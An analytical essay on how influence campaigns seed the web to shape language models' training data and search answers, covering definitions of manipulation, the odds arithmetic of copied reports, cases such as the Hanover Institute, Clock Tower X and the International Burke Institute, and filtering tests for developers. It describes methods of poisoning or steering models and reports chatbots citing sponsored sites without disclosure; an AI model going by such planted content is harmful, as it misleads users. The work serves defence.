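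The model itself is probably not the victim of any manipulation. Pretraining adjusts its parameters to predict each page better, and the model can't weigh a page before that happens. If manipulation means influence that bypasses reason or that the target can't notice, then every page manipulates the model, including encyclopedia articles. The trickery account could separate true pages from false ones, but Noggle's definition concerns a person's mental states, and it is unclear whether a model has any. Klenk's definition likewise requires a target that can have and understand reasons.

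A campaign can deceive a developer. If an engineer reads the page, believes the residents' group is genuine and decides to keep the page, the firm has used both trickery and secrecy. But with billions of documents to process, usually nobody at the company reads the page or forms a belief about it, so the firm gets past the developer's checks without deceiving anyone there. Klenk's account fits better if the firm wrote the page to score well with a quality classifier, because the firm then wanted the developer to keep the page and didn't care whether the developer had any reason to.

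The woman in the town is the clearest victim because she has beliefs, and perhaps a vote on the mine. On the trickery account, the firm has manipulated her if she now wrongly believes her neighbours support the mine, even if the water is fine. The firm can do this without ever having heard of her, just as a company that fools a newspaper also misleads readers it will never meet.

The secrecy account also applies to her, but too broadly, because she can't see any of the pages that shaped what the model learned, including the honest ones. It can distinguish honest pages from manipulative ones only if secrecy means what each source hid rather than what the reader can't see. Klenk's account has a similar problem. A model often repeats a conclusion without the argument for it, so anyone who publishes mainly to shape models' answers, possibly including the health ministry, may be indifferent to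 whether readers see reasons.

A model can mislead a user about a source even when nobody intended it. Suppose a mining company labels a page as its own, but the developer's software strips out the label along with other repeated footers. The user then knows as little about the source as if the company had hidden its name, but the company hasn't manipulated her. A developer who wants to identify manipulation should therefore look at what a campaign did before the crawler collected its pages.

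### Making a claim look better supported than it is

Barnhill's suggestion was to find the feature that prompted the complaint. The trouble with the invented residents' group seems to be that it made a claim look better supported than it was, and probability theory can make this more exact. How far a report supports a claim depends on the ratio

L = P(said if true) / P(said if false)

L is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. A reader updates the odds on a claim by multiplying them by L. If a water tester would call safe wells safe 90% of the time and unsafe wells safe 10% of the time, the tester's report that the wells are safe has an L of 9. If a source would say the same thing whether or not it were true, L is 1, and its report should not change the odds.

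Payment tends to push L towards 1, because whoever pays usually wants the same message whatever the facts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. As a rough estimate, if 38% of the drugs deserved an unfavourable conclusion and both kinds of sponsor tested the same mix, the company-sponsored reports failed to reach that conclusion for at least 87% of the poor drugs. On these assumptions, learning only that such a report was not unfavourable gives an L of at most 1.15 in favour of the drug. But the companies may have sponsored more promising drugs, in which case the gap is weaker evidence of bias.

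A payer's interest can also raise L. If the mining company admits that one of the wells is contaminated, its admission is more convincing than the same claim from its opponents.

Coordination affects how many separate reports there really are. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If source X makes a claim and source Y then agrees, the reader should multiply X's own ratio by a second one:

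P(Y agrees if X says it and it is true) / P(Y agrees if X says it and it is false)

A blind follower agrees every time, so the second ratio is 1/1 and Y adds no support. Goldman shows that the same can be true of a follower who copies only some of the time. A website that reprints 80% of a ministry's press releases, whether or not they are true, has a ratio of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Y adds support only if it is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

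The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a dependent source can still add support, because a sensible person checks before following someone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett responds with an example in which Chad copies from Beth on a logic exam. If he copies blindly, his answer adds nothing to hers. If he instead checks her answers, catching half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer, he is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement has an L of 2. Barnett concludes that Chad's answer wasn't completely dependent, since nobody could have been certain in advance that he would agree.

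Lackey and Barnett disagree partly about what "dependent" means. Either could say that a newspaper that checks a press release before printing it adds something, while a site that just pastes it in does not.

Sources can also depend on each other without any contact. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts. The method is right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies it, so their shared verdict is no better evidence than one person's. Dependence by itself is therefore not a sign of manipulation. Ten honest newspapers that rely on one laboratory's results provide roughly one report about the wells, while fifty residents who plan a joint publication may provide close to fifty if each of them tested a different well.

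Concealment stops readers from allowing for any of this. If they think ten residents wrote the ten pages that the mining company paid for, they can't treat the pages as one report from an interested party. These points suggest a definition in which a campaign manipulates when it hides payment or coordination that would give an informed reader good reason to trust its pages less. Open advocacy doesn't meet this definition, even when someone organises and pays for it. A developer can also apply the definition without knowing whether the wells are safe, because L depends on what the source would have said if they were safe and if they weren't.

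The account covers only one kind of manipulation, the kind a developer can look for without taking sides. It leaves out the father's guilt trip and the politician's warning in Stanley's example, because neither depends on hiding where a report came from.

### Ten reports that the wells are safe

An example shows how much the number of independent reports matters. Suppose a reader initially puts the odds that the wells are safe at 1:4, a probability of 20%. The reader then finds ten reports that they are safe, each with an L of 2.

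If the reports are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by 2 ten times. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the odds become 1,024/4, or 256:1. If the ten reports are copies of one report, the reader should multiply by 2 only once, which gives 2/4, or 1:2.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent observations among n observations when each pair has a correlation of r:

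n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten reports and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Raising 2 to that power gives about 3.5, and dividing by 4 gives odds of roughly 0.9:1.

| How the ten reports are related | Effective number of reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 256:1 | 99.6% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.6:1 | 91% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.9:1 | 47% |
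| Copies of one report | 1 | 1:2 | 33% |

Someone who mistakes ten copies of one report for ten independent reports sets their odds 512 times too high, and becomes almost certain of a claim they should still consider probably false. Even a correlation of 0.1 between reports makes a large difference. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent reports stays below 2 however many reports there are, so the odds could not rise above 1:1.

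The formula is only a heuristic here. It normally measures how precise an average is, and a correlation doesn't fully determine how much evidence a set of agreeing reports provides. Suppose each source would make the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, and that the ten sources are equally likely to have all copied one source or all worked separately. The correlation between any two reports, given whether the claim is true, is again 0.5. But if all ten make the claim, the odds come to almost exactly 1:2, as if there were only one report. Ten sources working separately would very rarely all make the claim, so their agreement is a strong sign of copying.

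### What a model learns from copies

Pretraining resembles the mistake of counting copies as independent reports. A developer trains a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. The total loss is a sum over all the documents, so ten copies of a page contribute ten equal terms. Similarly, a reader who assumes that reports are independent adds log L to the log odds once for every report. Neither sum gives less weight to reports with the same origin, which is one reason to remove duplicates before training.

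The analogy has limits, because a model learns to predict text and can learn that company websites tend to call wells safe without treating the wells as safe. Each additional copy also has less effect. Once a model predicts a page almost perfectly, its loss on the next copy is close to zero and it has little left to learn. The experiment by Graf and colleagues fits this, since raising the planted text from the middle dose to the highest barely moved their largest model any further before post-training. If the model had treated every repetition as an independent report, its preference should have kept moving towards certainty.

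Rewritten versions of a page may keep affecting a model for longer than exact copies, because each contains some new wording to predict. Post-training can then change the model's answer again. The 256:1 odds therefore describe a naive reader and are not a reliable guide to how confident a model will be.

### Checking the argument instead of the source

Someone could object that the source of a good argument shouldn't matter. A proof is valid no matter who wrote it, and a table of water measurements can be accurate no matter who paid for it. A developer who downweights a page because of its author may lose sound arguments and useful data.

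This is right about anything a reader can check completely. Once a mathematician has verified a proof, learning that a lobbyist paid for it gives no reason to doubt it. The same is true of a calculation anyone can repeat. A developer who discovers a hidden sponsor therefore has less reason to downweight the sponsor's mathematics than its account of what happened in the town.

But people take most claims about the world on trust. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and he thinks such statements make up a large part of most expert arguments. The woman in the mining town can't easily test every well. She can check the arithmetic in a table of results, but she can't tell whether the firm left out some samples or took them somewhere other than where it says. If two hydrologists disagree about what the results mean, she is in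 a poor position to choose between them. A model in pretraining is in a worse position, because it learns from the table without checking anything.

She could judge the two sides by how they argue. Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the first is probably better informed. He also warns that speed and polish are unreliable signs, since a well-coached witness can have both. A campaign with a language model can now answer every objection fluently for very little money, so how well a page argues is probably less informative than it was when Goldman wrote.

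Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* suggests that much of the time, laypeople don't know which experts have a stake in the outcome. An expert's sponsors are among the easier things for a layperson to check, provided nobody has hidden their names.

Goldman thinks that past performance may be the best guide, because some claims that only experts can assess today become easy to check later. Anyone in the right place on the right day can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly. Similarly, if a company forecasts that the wells will stay within the legal limit for five years, residents can later check the results and decide how far to trust its next forecast. They can't judge the company this way if it published the forecast under the name of a residents' group it invented, because it can drop that name and use another.

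## How well do concealment, coordination and payment mark out manipulation?

Hiding who wrote or paid for a page is the best sign of manipulation that a developer can look for without judging the page's claims. Coordination and payment are poor signs on their own, because unions, charities and news agencies coordinate their work and pay people to do it. They are much better signs when someone hides them. But even a test for hidden sponsors works best on careless campaigns, and it misses people who openly publish a misleading selection of true facts.

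### How platforms came to judge conduct

Social media companies faced this problem before AI developers did. Russian operatives posed as Americans on Facebook around the 2016 US election, and many of their posts were opinions, which nobody could show to be false. Facebook needed grounds for removing the posts that did not depend on their content. In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, its head of cybersecurity policy, described "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as groups of pages or people who "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues note in *Puppets or partners?* (2026) that this wording concerns behaviour rather than types of account.

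*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), by the researcher Camille François, offers a broader scheme that separates manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. For the page about the mine, the actor is the public relations firm, the behaviour is inventing a residents' group, and the content is what the page says about the wells. Each needs different evidence. An investigator may need leaked documents to identify the firm, but could learn by asking around the town that the group doesn't exist.

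The EU's diplomatic service defines "foreign information manipulation and interference" as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that could harm values, procedures and political processes, and that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The content need not be false. The definition is useful for diplomats, but a developer couldn't apply it as a test because it doesn't say what makes behaviour manipulative. Deciding what harms a society's values is also a political judgement.

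The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised Facebook's version in *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020). Douek argued that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, so someone has to draw the line, and Facebook was drawing it largely out of public view. For example, Gleicher's definition, read literally, covers the TikTok users and K-pop fans who encouraged one another in June 2020 to book tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they had no plans to attend. They were real people with sincere political views, but they worked together to mislead the organisers about what they were doing.

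Rogers and Righetti (2025), whose work Kunst and colleagues summarise, showed that Meta, Facebook's parent company, also gradually narrowed the definition from people and organisations in general to "adversarial threat actors". The same conduct can now count or not count depending on who is behind it. This may be a sensible way to use a limited number of investigators, but it brings back the judgement about actors that a test of behaviour was supposed to avoid.

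A developer building a training corpus also has less evidence than Facebook did. Facebook can see which devices log in to an account and which accounts share a phone number, while a web crawl contains pages, addresses and some technical traces.

### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing reports on Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism. It published 124 of them between 6 and 14 August, including 73 on two of those days, and they total more than 560,000 words. These counts come from a Guardian investigation published on 26 August and summarised in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). The Guardian found no named researchers, no physical address and no sign that the institute exists as a legal entity anywhere. The site's terms of use are governed by the law of the state where the institute was established, but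 they don't name that state.

Nearly every headline on the site is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?". 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the site also has an llms.txt file, which makes a website easier for language models to read. 404 Media tested three of the site's reports with an AI detector called Pangram, which classified them as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* describes a similar test of 12 reports with another detector, GPTZero, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but the similar results from these two, together with the speed of publication, make heavy use of AI very likely.

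The Israeli government paid for the work. The Jerusalem Post traced the arrangement through filings under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people doing political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register. Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam, worked through Havas Media Germany, which hired Piro, a New York media company. Piro disclosed two work orders, one for $900,000 and one for $100,000. The filings don't show how much of this money Piro received or how much went to Hanover.

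Hanover did disclose this connection. For instance, the footer of Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) names Piro, Havas and LaPam and directs readers to the Justice Department. Piro filed that report with the department on 7 August, the day after the publishing spree began. The Jerusalem Post found that the website also says that, because of its funding, it does not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral".

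The site may not always have been so open. According to Porath (2026), in *Israel's flailing chatbot army*, the site originally said it had no external funding. The footer was there by 7 August, so the site may have carried contradictory statements for a while. A developer's view of Hanover could therefore depend on when a crawler visited.

Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the firm's work was meant to "counter misinformation about Israel with verifiable information". In a statement quoted by 404 Media, Hanover defended its lack of bylines by saying that "accountability for the material is not anonymous", because each page names the distributor. Hanover said it doesn't name its researchers because findings should be judged by their sources and because the subject attracts harassment. It also maintains that its funder doesn't choose topics, see drafts or approve conclusions,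 according to AIthropology Lab's Hebrew-language analysis *לייצר את המקור כדי לייצר את התשובה* (2026).

The claim about topics is hard to reconcile with the smaller work order. That order covers content about Israel and, in The Jerusalem Post's paraphrase, "other subjects identified by the client and the ministry". The filings don't prove that this order paid for Hanover, and a funder could choose broad subjects without interfering in individual reports. Still, outsiders can't check Hanover's account of its independence.

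The reports' findings are more mixed than the word "propaganda" suggests. Hanover Institute's *Have Israeli Heavy Bombs Wiped Out Entire Families and Neighborhoods?* (2026) answers "Yes", at least for families in cases that news organisations have reconstructed. Another report finds only weak support for the idea, promoted by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents. The study of popular explainer videos found that 19 of 36 stated a contested claim as fact. Of 50 such claims, 30 matched the Palestinian narrative and 19 the Israeli one, and the videos named each side about equally often as committing violence.

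Even so, The Guardian found that the reports consistently framed evidence in ways that softened criticism of Israel. For instance, 20 of the reports respond to human rights groups' allegations of genocide or apartheid by stating that no court has reached a final verdict. A 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments appears 454 times across 88 reports. In 55 cases, the reports attribute casualty and aid figures to "a party to the events," although they use that phrase for both Israeli and Palestinian figures.

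Some chatbots used the site within weeks. Politico got ChatGPT to cite it in response to neutral questions. In similar tests by The Jerusalem Post, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover when asked whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world. Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok used no sources. These were a few informal tests of retrieval, so they don't show how often ordinary users see Hanover's work or whether any model has learned from it.

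Hanover is therefore a difficult case for a test of concealment. It has the name and appearance of an independent research institute, and Alice Lee of NewsGuard called it a "perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank. But anyone who reads to the bottom of a page can find out who is behind it. Once the false claim about funding was gone, Hanover was closer to open, paid advocacy with a misleading presentation than to a covert operation, and a developer would have trouble justifying a decision to downweight it for hiding its sponsor.

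### Missing names and false names

The International Burke Institute, a website registered in February 2025, looks similar at first. It describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel and publishes research and a "sovereignty index" of countries. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that were promoting the site. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The index favoured Russia, and the site's country reports criticised France, Germany, the United States and the EU.

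OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the Burke website's supposed experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The website credited one, copied from the Migration Policy Institute, to Kate Howell, supposedly a Burke expert, and used a photograph of a real Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site also listed at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never heard of it. Meta, which disrupted related accounts, found that the operators had tried to place made-up papers by made-up authors on genuine academic websites.

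The institute rejects the allegations. In a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post, it said it operates in Israel and publishes original research, alongside a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The misattributed articles contradict the claim of full attribution. It is less clear whether the institute operates in Israel. OpenAI found traces suggesting that a few real people there may have represented it, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the accounts in Russia.

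The two institutes show why a developer should treat a missing name differently from a false one. Hanover doesn't name its researchers, and any reader who looks for a byline can see that and trust the report less. Readers of the Burke website see a name, a photograph and an affiliation, so they have no reason to be more cautious. Legitimate publishers also commonly omit bylines. *The Economist* leaves most of its articles unsigned, and governments and international organisations often publish under an institutional name. Dissidents and whistleblowers may face prison or dismissal if they sign what they write.

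A dissident who writes under the pseudonym "Citizen 12" isn't claiming to be anyone in particular, but the invented residents' group in the mining town falsely claims to speak for the neighbours. A developer could reasonably ignore missing names and pseudonyms, and look for false claims about who someone is, what they know or whom they represent. This approach would miss some paid writers, because they can hide behind pseudonyms too.

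A developer can check some of these claims automatically, using software to compare an article with earlier copies, search for an author's other work, and look for the same photograph under a different name. But plenty of genuine writers have published only once, and small charities often have poor websites. Other clues need a person with the right knowledge to spot them. A Burke article about Germany referred to its "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of a Slavic word for "traffic light", the usual nickname for a coalition of red, yellow and green parties.

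Routine removal of duplicates could make the problem with the Burke website worse. Dolma 3 keeps the latest version a crawler found, so if the crawler visited the Burke copy of an article after the original, the copy with the wrong author could replace the original in the corpus. The article's facts would still be right, but the model might associate them with the wrong person and with an institute that borrowed its reputation.

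Concealment is hardest to detect when a real expert signs a text that someone else wrote. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, posed no health risk to humans. All three were scientists from outside Monsanto, which made Roundup, and they thanked its staff for scientific support. In an email released in 2017 in lawsuits against Monsanto, a company scientist suggested that Monsanto write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that it had handled the 2000 review that way.

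The journal retracted the review in late 2025, citing concerns that included Monsanto's undisclosed part in writing it. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that the acknowledgements properly described the company's involvement. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous. For 17 years, a developer who checked the review would have found real authors, a reputable journal and an acknowledgement of help from industry, with no sign that the company might have written the text. Other publications cited the review and repeated its conclusions, and downweighting the original now would not affect those publications.

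### Coordination leaves traces, and so do ordinary organisations

Websites that look unrelated often share technical details. Two sites with the same advertising or analytics account number probably have a common operator, because the provider uses that number to identify which account to credit. Sites may also share a server, a page template or a registration date, and publish nearly identical text within minutes of each other. On social media, investigators can look at who responds to whom. Michigan Public (2024) reported on a network that targeted Canadians. According to DFRLab, the network's fake accounts mostly interacted with other fake accounts.

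Each of these clues has innocent explanations. A web design agency may use one analytics account for all its clients, and a cheap hosting company can put thousands of unrelated sites on one server. Hundreds of newspapers print the same story from a news agency. Dozens of journalists publish articles about a medical study in the same minute because the journal asked them to wait until then.

Much of politics also consists of organising people. A union may ask 5,000 members to send the same letter about their pensions, and an environmental group may ask supporters to sign a petition against the mine. If the letter carries the union's name, readers know that 5,000 people didn't each write it independently. The petition may be good evidence of what residents want, though it is very weak evidence about what is in the wells.

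A developer therefore needs to know whether separate sources share a plan and whether readers can tell. A technical trace can help answer only the first question. For the second, the developer has to check how each site describes its owner and its relationship to the other sites.

New tools can remove most of the traces of coordination. Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many verified people post variations of a centrally planned message that AI has written for them. In their opening example, an app notifies 5,000 users that the public debate over a tax bill is going badly. Each user taps twice and posts an AI-written caption that suits their background and style. The topic soon trends, and to an outsider the posts look spontaneous.

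In the app, an organiser chooses the message, sometimes with help from AI that monitors online discussion. A language model then writes a version for each user, drawing on that person's past posts. The organiser sees which versions get a response and adjusts the next message. Older campaigns could often be detected by their repeated wording, bursts of activity and new accounts. The app's messages vary in wording and come from real people whose accounts have genuine histories.

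Parts of this system are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that profiles political targets and generates content at scale. For other products they rely partly on marketing material, which they treat as evidence of what companies say their tools can do. There is good evidence that such tools exist, but much less evidence about how many people use them or whether they change anyone's mind.

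People who take part may sincerely agree with what they post. Kunst and colleagues consider whether these apps let ordinary citizens combine their influence, as a union does, against elites who already get more attention. They also consider whether the apps reduce citizens to mouthpieces for an organiser the audience can't see. In either case, the users are real, but the campaign conceals the central direction behind their posts.

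If users post only messages they agree with, 5,000 posts show about as much support for a position as 5,000 signatures on a petition. But if the posts all say that the tax bill will raise rents, and nobody checked, together they are about as much evidence about rents as a single report. Duplicate removal would miss the reworded posts, and a blocklist would be useless because the posts could appear on any forum or comment page that crawlers can reach.

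Kunst and colleagues want governments to regulate the companies that run these apps, partly by classifying them as political action committees, the US bodies that must report money raised and spent on campaigns. That might eventually give a developer a list of campaigns and organisers to check, but not a way to tell which posts in a corpus came from an app.

### Payment is easiest to see when someone declares it

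A developer can find some payments in public disclosures. The FARA register contains registered agents' contracts and copies of the material they distribute. The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that lobby EU institutions, with information about their funding. News sites label sponsored articles, and scientific journals usually require authors to state who funded their research.

Payment alone would be a bad reason to downweight a page, since almost everything professionals write is paid for. A charity pays the researcher who studies river pollution, and a newspaper pays the reporter who covers it. Many employers also care what their writers conclude. A clean-water charity would probably be unhappy if its researcher declared a polluting mine harmless, although it might publish the finding anyway.

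Established organisations don't always identify who pays for what either. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, says in *Research Integrity* that individuals, foundations and corporations support it, but that it does not share donor information with other organisations. A reader can learn more about who funded a Hanover report than about which donors, if any, have an interest in a particular Manhattan Institute paper. A rule based only on whether a page discloses its funder would therefore favour Hanover, but disclosure doesn't make Hanover more independent. Its distributor works for a government under contract, while the Manhattan Institute says that it does no contract research and that its scholars' conclusions are their own.

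Clock Tower X, the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, is another case of disclosed payment. In its $46.5 million contract with Israel, Parscale promised to deploy websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which carries an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) counted nine sites, including one about Israel's commitment to peace and another about Hamas. Parscale's team built a simulated AI platform to test what it would pick up, and found that it favoured well-sourced, factual and tightly organised pages.

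Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew worked on the sites, told Axios that the aim is to make facts "eligible" for retrieval, and that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. Companies do the same thing when they optimise their pages for search engines. If a developer objected to well-structured, well-sourced pages simply because someone wanted a chatbot to find them, it would also have to object to pages from many hospitals and universities.

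Each Clock Tower X site has a footer stating that the company distributes the material on behalf of Israel. The sites look separate, but a reader who scrolls to the bottom of two of them will see the connection. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* describes Parscale and Israel as relatively transparent for foreign agents. It also quotes Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a US watchdog group, who argues that Israel's efforts are "anything but normal lobbying activity".

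The table compares the three operations.

| | Hanover Institute | Clock Tower X | International Burke Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers see | A US policy institute | Nine or more separate websites | An expert community in Israel |
| Does the website disclose who is behind it? | Yes, in the footer | Yes, in the footer | No |
| Named authors | None | Not reported | Real academics, some credited with work they didn't write |
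| How outsiders learned who was involved | The distributor's own filings and footer | The company's own filings and footer | OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts promoting it |

FARA disclosures follow a standard wording, so a developer could remove many registered agents' pages with a simple text search. That search would probably catch Hanover and Clock Tower X, but it would miss the Burke website, whose operators hid far more. Filtering this way would penalise campaigns for being open and give future clients a reason to hire someone who doesn't register. US law makes it a crime to deliberately avoid registering, which should deter some American firms but is unlikely to deter an operator in Russia.

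A register is more useful for checking what a website claims about itself. If the site says it has no outside funding but a filing shows a contract with a government, a developer has found a false statement. This check would have shown that Hanover's original claim was false. It would not penalise a registered agent whose pages say plainly who paid for them.

### Does a disclosure in the footer reach the model?

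The Hanover Institute report on explainer videos mentions the Israeli government's role only in its footer, and that disclosure may well be removed before a model learns from the page. Software that extracts text from web pages is meant to keep the main article and drop menus, sidebars and footers. The body of the report contains a section on methods and limitations, a set of frequently asked questions and a list of sources. Without the footer, it reads like a study by an ordinary research institute.

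Even if the extraction software kept the whole footer, the step in Dolma 3 that removes long repeated passages could still cut it from most of the reports. At about 225 characters, the disclosure alone is too short for that step to remove, but it is below a standard description of the institute and long lists of links, which together are well over the 500-byte minimum.

This is an inference from how these steps work, not the result of a test on Hanover's pages. A developer could easily test it by running a few hundred pages from registered agents through its own software and counting how many disclosures remain. Common Crawl stores the original page code as well as extracted text, so a developer could start from the code, find the disclosure before extracting the text, and attach it to the article as a label.

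The question already matters for Clock Tower X. *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* reports that Drop Site found the company's sites in Common Crawl, though only as "a drop in the bucket". Their presence there doesn't show that any developer trained a model on them.

A chatbot with retrieval can read the live page but may still leave out the disclosure. Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org, one of the Clock Tower X sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the connection to Israel, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. When asked separately whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed another of the sites as its top source, without the disclosure that might have made the user doubt the answer.

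A developer whose software drops a disclosure is partly responsible for its absence. But a publisher that writes mainly for chatbots, and knows they often skip footers, could easily name the sponsor in the first paragraph. Not doing so is some evidence that the publisher would prefer users not to know about the sponsor.

### Misleading people with true reports

A campaign can also pass every test of conduct and still mislead people. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2020) models how this can happen, inspired by the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

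In their model, scientists are trying to find out which of two options works better. One has a known success rate. The other is slightly better, but nobody knows this at the start. Scientists who think the second option is better keep testing it and share their results. Because luck plays a part, some honest tests make it look worse. Policymakers run no tests themselves but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that make the better option look worse.

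The propagandist never invents or alters a result. Even so, in many simulations the scientists end up agreeing on the truth while the policymakers become confident of the opposite. The strategy works best when each study is small, because small studies are more often misleading by chance, which gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

The effect can be strong. Suppose the wells in the mining town are safe, and 100 small, independent studies each have an 80% chance of getting the right answer. About 80 will find that the wells are safe, and about 20 will find that they aren't. Each result should change a reader's odds by a factor of 4, which is 80% divided by 20%.

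A resident starts with even odds that the wells are safe, then reads local newspaper reports of ten typical studies. Eight found the wells safe and two found them unsafe, so the odds of safety become 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. A group opposed to the mine then sends the resident the other 18 studies that found a problem, with the authors' names and correct figures. The resident now has eight studies that found the wells safe and 20 that found them unsafe. If the resident treats them all as a fair sample, the odds become 4¹², or nearly 17 million to 1, that the wells are unsafe.

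The mistake is treating the 18 studies as a fair sample. If the resident knew that the group had searched all 100 studies and found only 20 that supported its case, the resident would have strong evidence that the wells are safe, because in an unsafe town the group should have found about 80. But the group hasn't told the resident how much it left out, and disclosing who funds it wouldn't reveal that either.

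This is manipulation on Noggle's account if the group is trying to give the resident a mistaken belief, but not under a definition that requires hidden payment or coordination, since the group is open about both. Nearly all advocates select evidence, and readers often expect them to. A lawyer who presents only one side's case in court isn't usually manipulating the judge, because another lawyer presents the other side.

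Hanover's reports show how difficult this is to judge from outside. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has reached a verdict, and adds that there have been no trials or convictions. That is accurate, and the report does mention arrest warrants. A critic could respond that the absence of a verdict reveals little about what happened, because international trials take years and can't easily begin without the accused. The critic's own page might list the warrants without mentioning that there has been no trial. To decide which page misleads readers more, a developer would have to know what each left out and how much it mattered, and bylines, server addresses and funding registers don't contain that information.

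## Can a developer judge pages by what they say?

A developer can safely judge pages by what they say only for a narrow range of claims. For example, a developer can reasonably downweight pages that recommend drinking bleach to cure Covid-19. But most tests of content either make the developer take a side in a live dispute or remove good pages along with bad ones.

The best argument for judging content anyway is that honest people also publish falsehoods. Suppose a doctor sincerely believes in the bleach cure and recommends it on a personal website, under a real name and with no sponsor. A developer who looks for hidden payment or coordination will find none, even though the text is dangerous. Facebook judged posts by their content early in the pandemic. Rosen (2020) reported in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that the company had removed hundreds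 of thousands of items that could lead to physical harm, including claims that bleach cures the virus.

### Five tests of content

One option is to use software to find pages that repeat claims fact-checkers have rated false. A single fact-check can cover many pages. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles, or roughly 10,000 posts per article.

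Finding pages that mention a claim is easier than working out whether they support it. The page "Six false claims about the mine and your water" quotes opponents' claims to dispute them, so a crude matching program would flag it for repeating them. Fact-checkers also check only a small fraction of what people publish, and they are unlikely to have investigated one small town's wells.

A developer can instead buy ratings of whole sites and apply each publisher's score to all its pages. NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. These include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, so the score partly reflects conduct. In *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard advertises coverage of more than 35,000 sources and mentions AI providers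 among its users. Those sources supply a large share of the news people read, but they make up a tiny share of the web. A site set up last month for an invented residents' group would probably have no score, so the developer would have to decide how to treat unrated sites.

A developer can remove topics without judging any page or publisher. The developer lists subjects, and software drops the pages about them. A developer can also use a legal ban list to exclude sites that a government or court has restricted. GDI proposed a similar exclusion list for sites tied to hostile states, though it would not have the force of law.

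The last option is a learned quality classifier like Dolma 3's, which scores pages by how closely they resemble chosen examples of good writing. The choice of examples defines good writing, so nobody has to write a definition.

This kind of classifier can favour whichever side of the mine debate has the more polished writers, even though it doesn't judge pages by their position on the mine. Pages by people who write in a dialect or a second language may also score lower if the good examples contain little writing like theirs.

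The table shows how each test would apply to the two pages about the mine.

| Test | Whose judgement the developer relies on | Likely effect on the two pages |
|---|---|---|
| Matching fact-checked claims | Fact-checkers | None, unless someone has checked the claims about the wells |
| Ratings of whole sites | A ratings company or research group | Depends on the sites' scores, if they have any |
| Removing topics | Whoever lists the topics | Removes both if mining is on the list |
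| Legal ban lists | A government, regulator or court | None, unless an authority has banned one of the sites |
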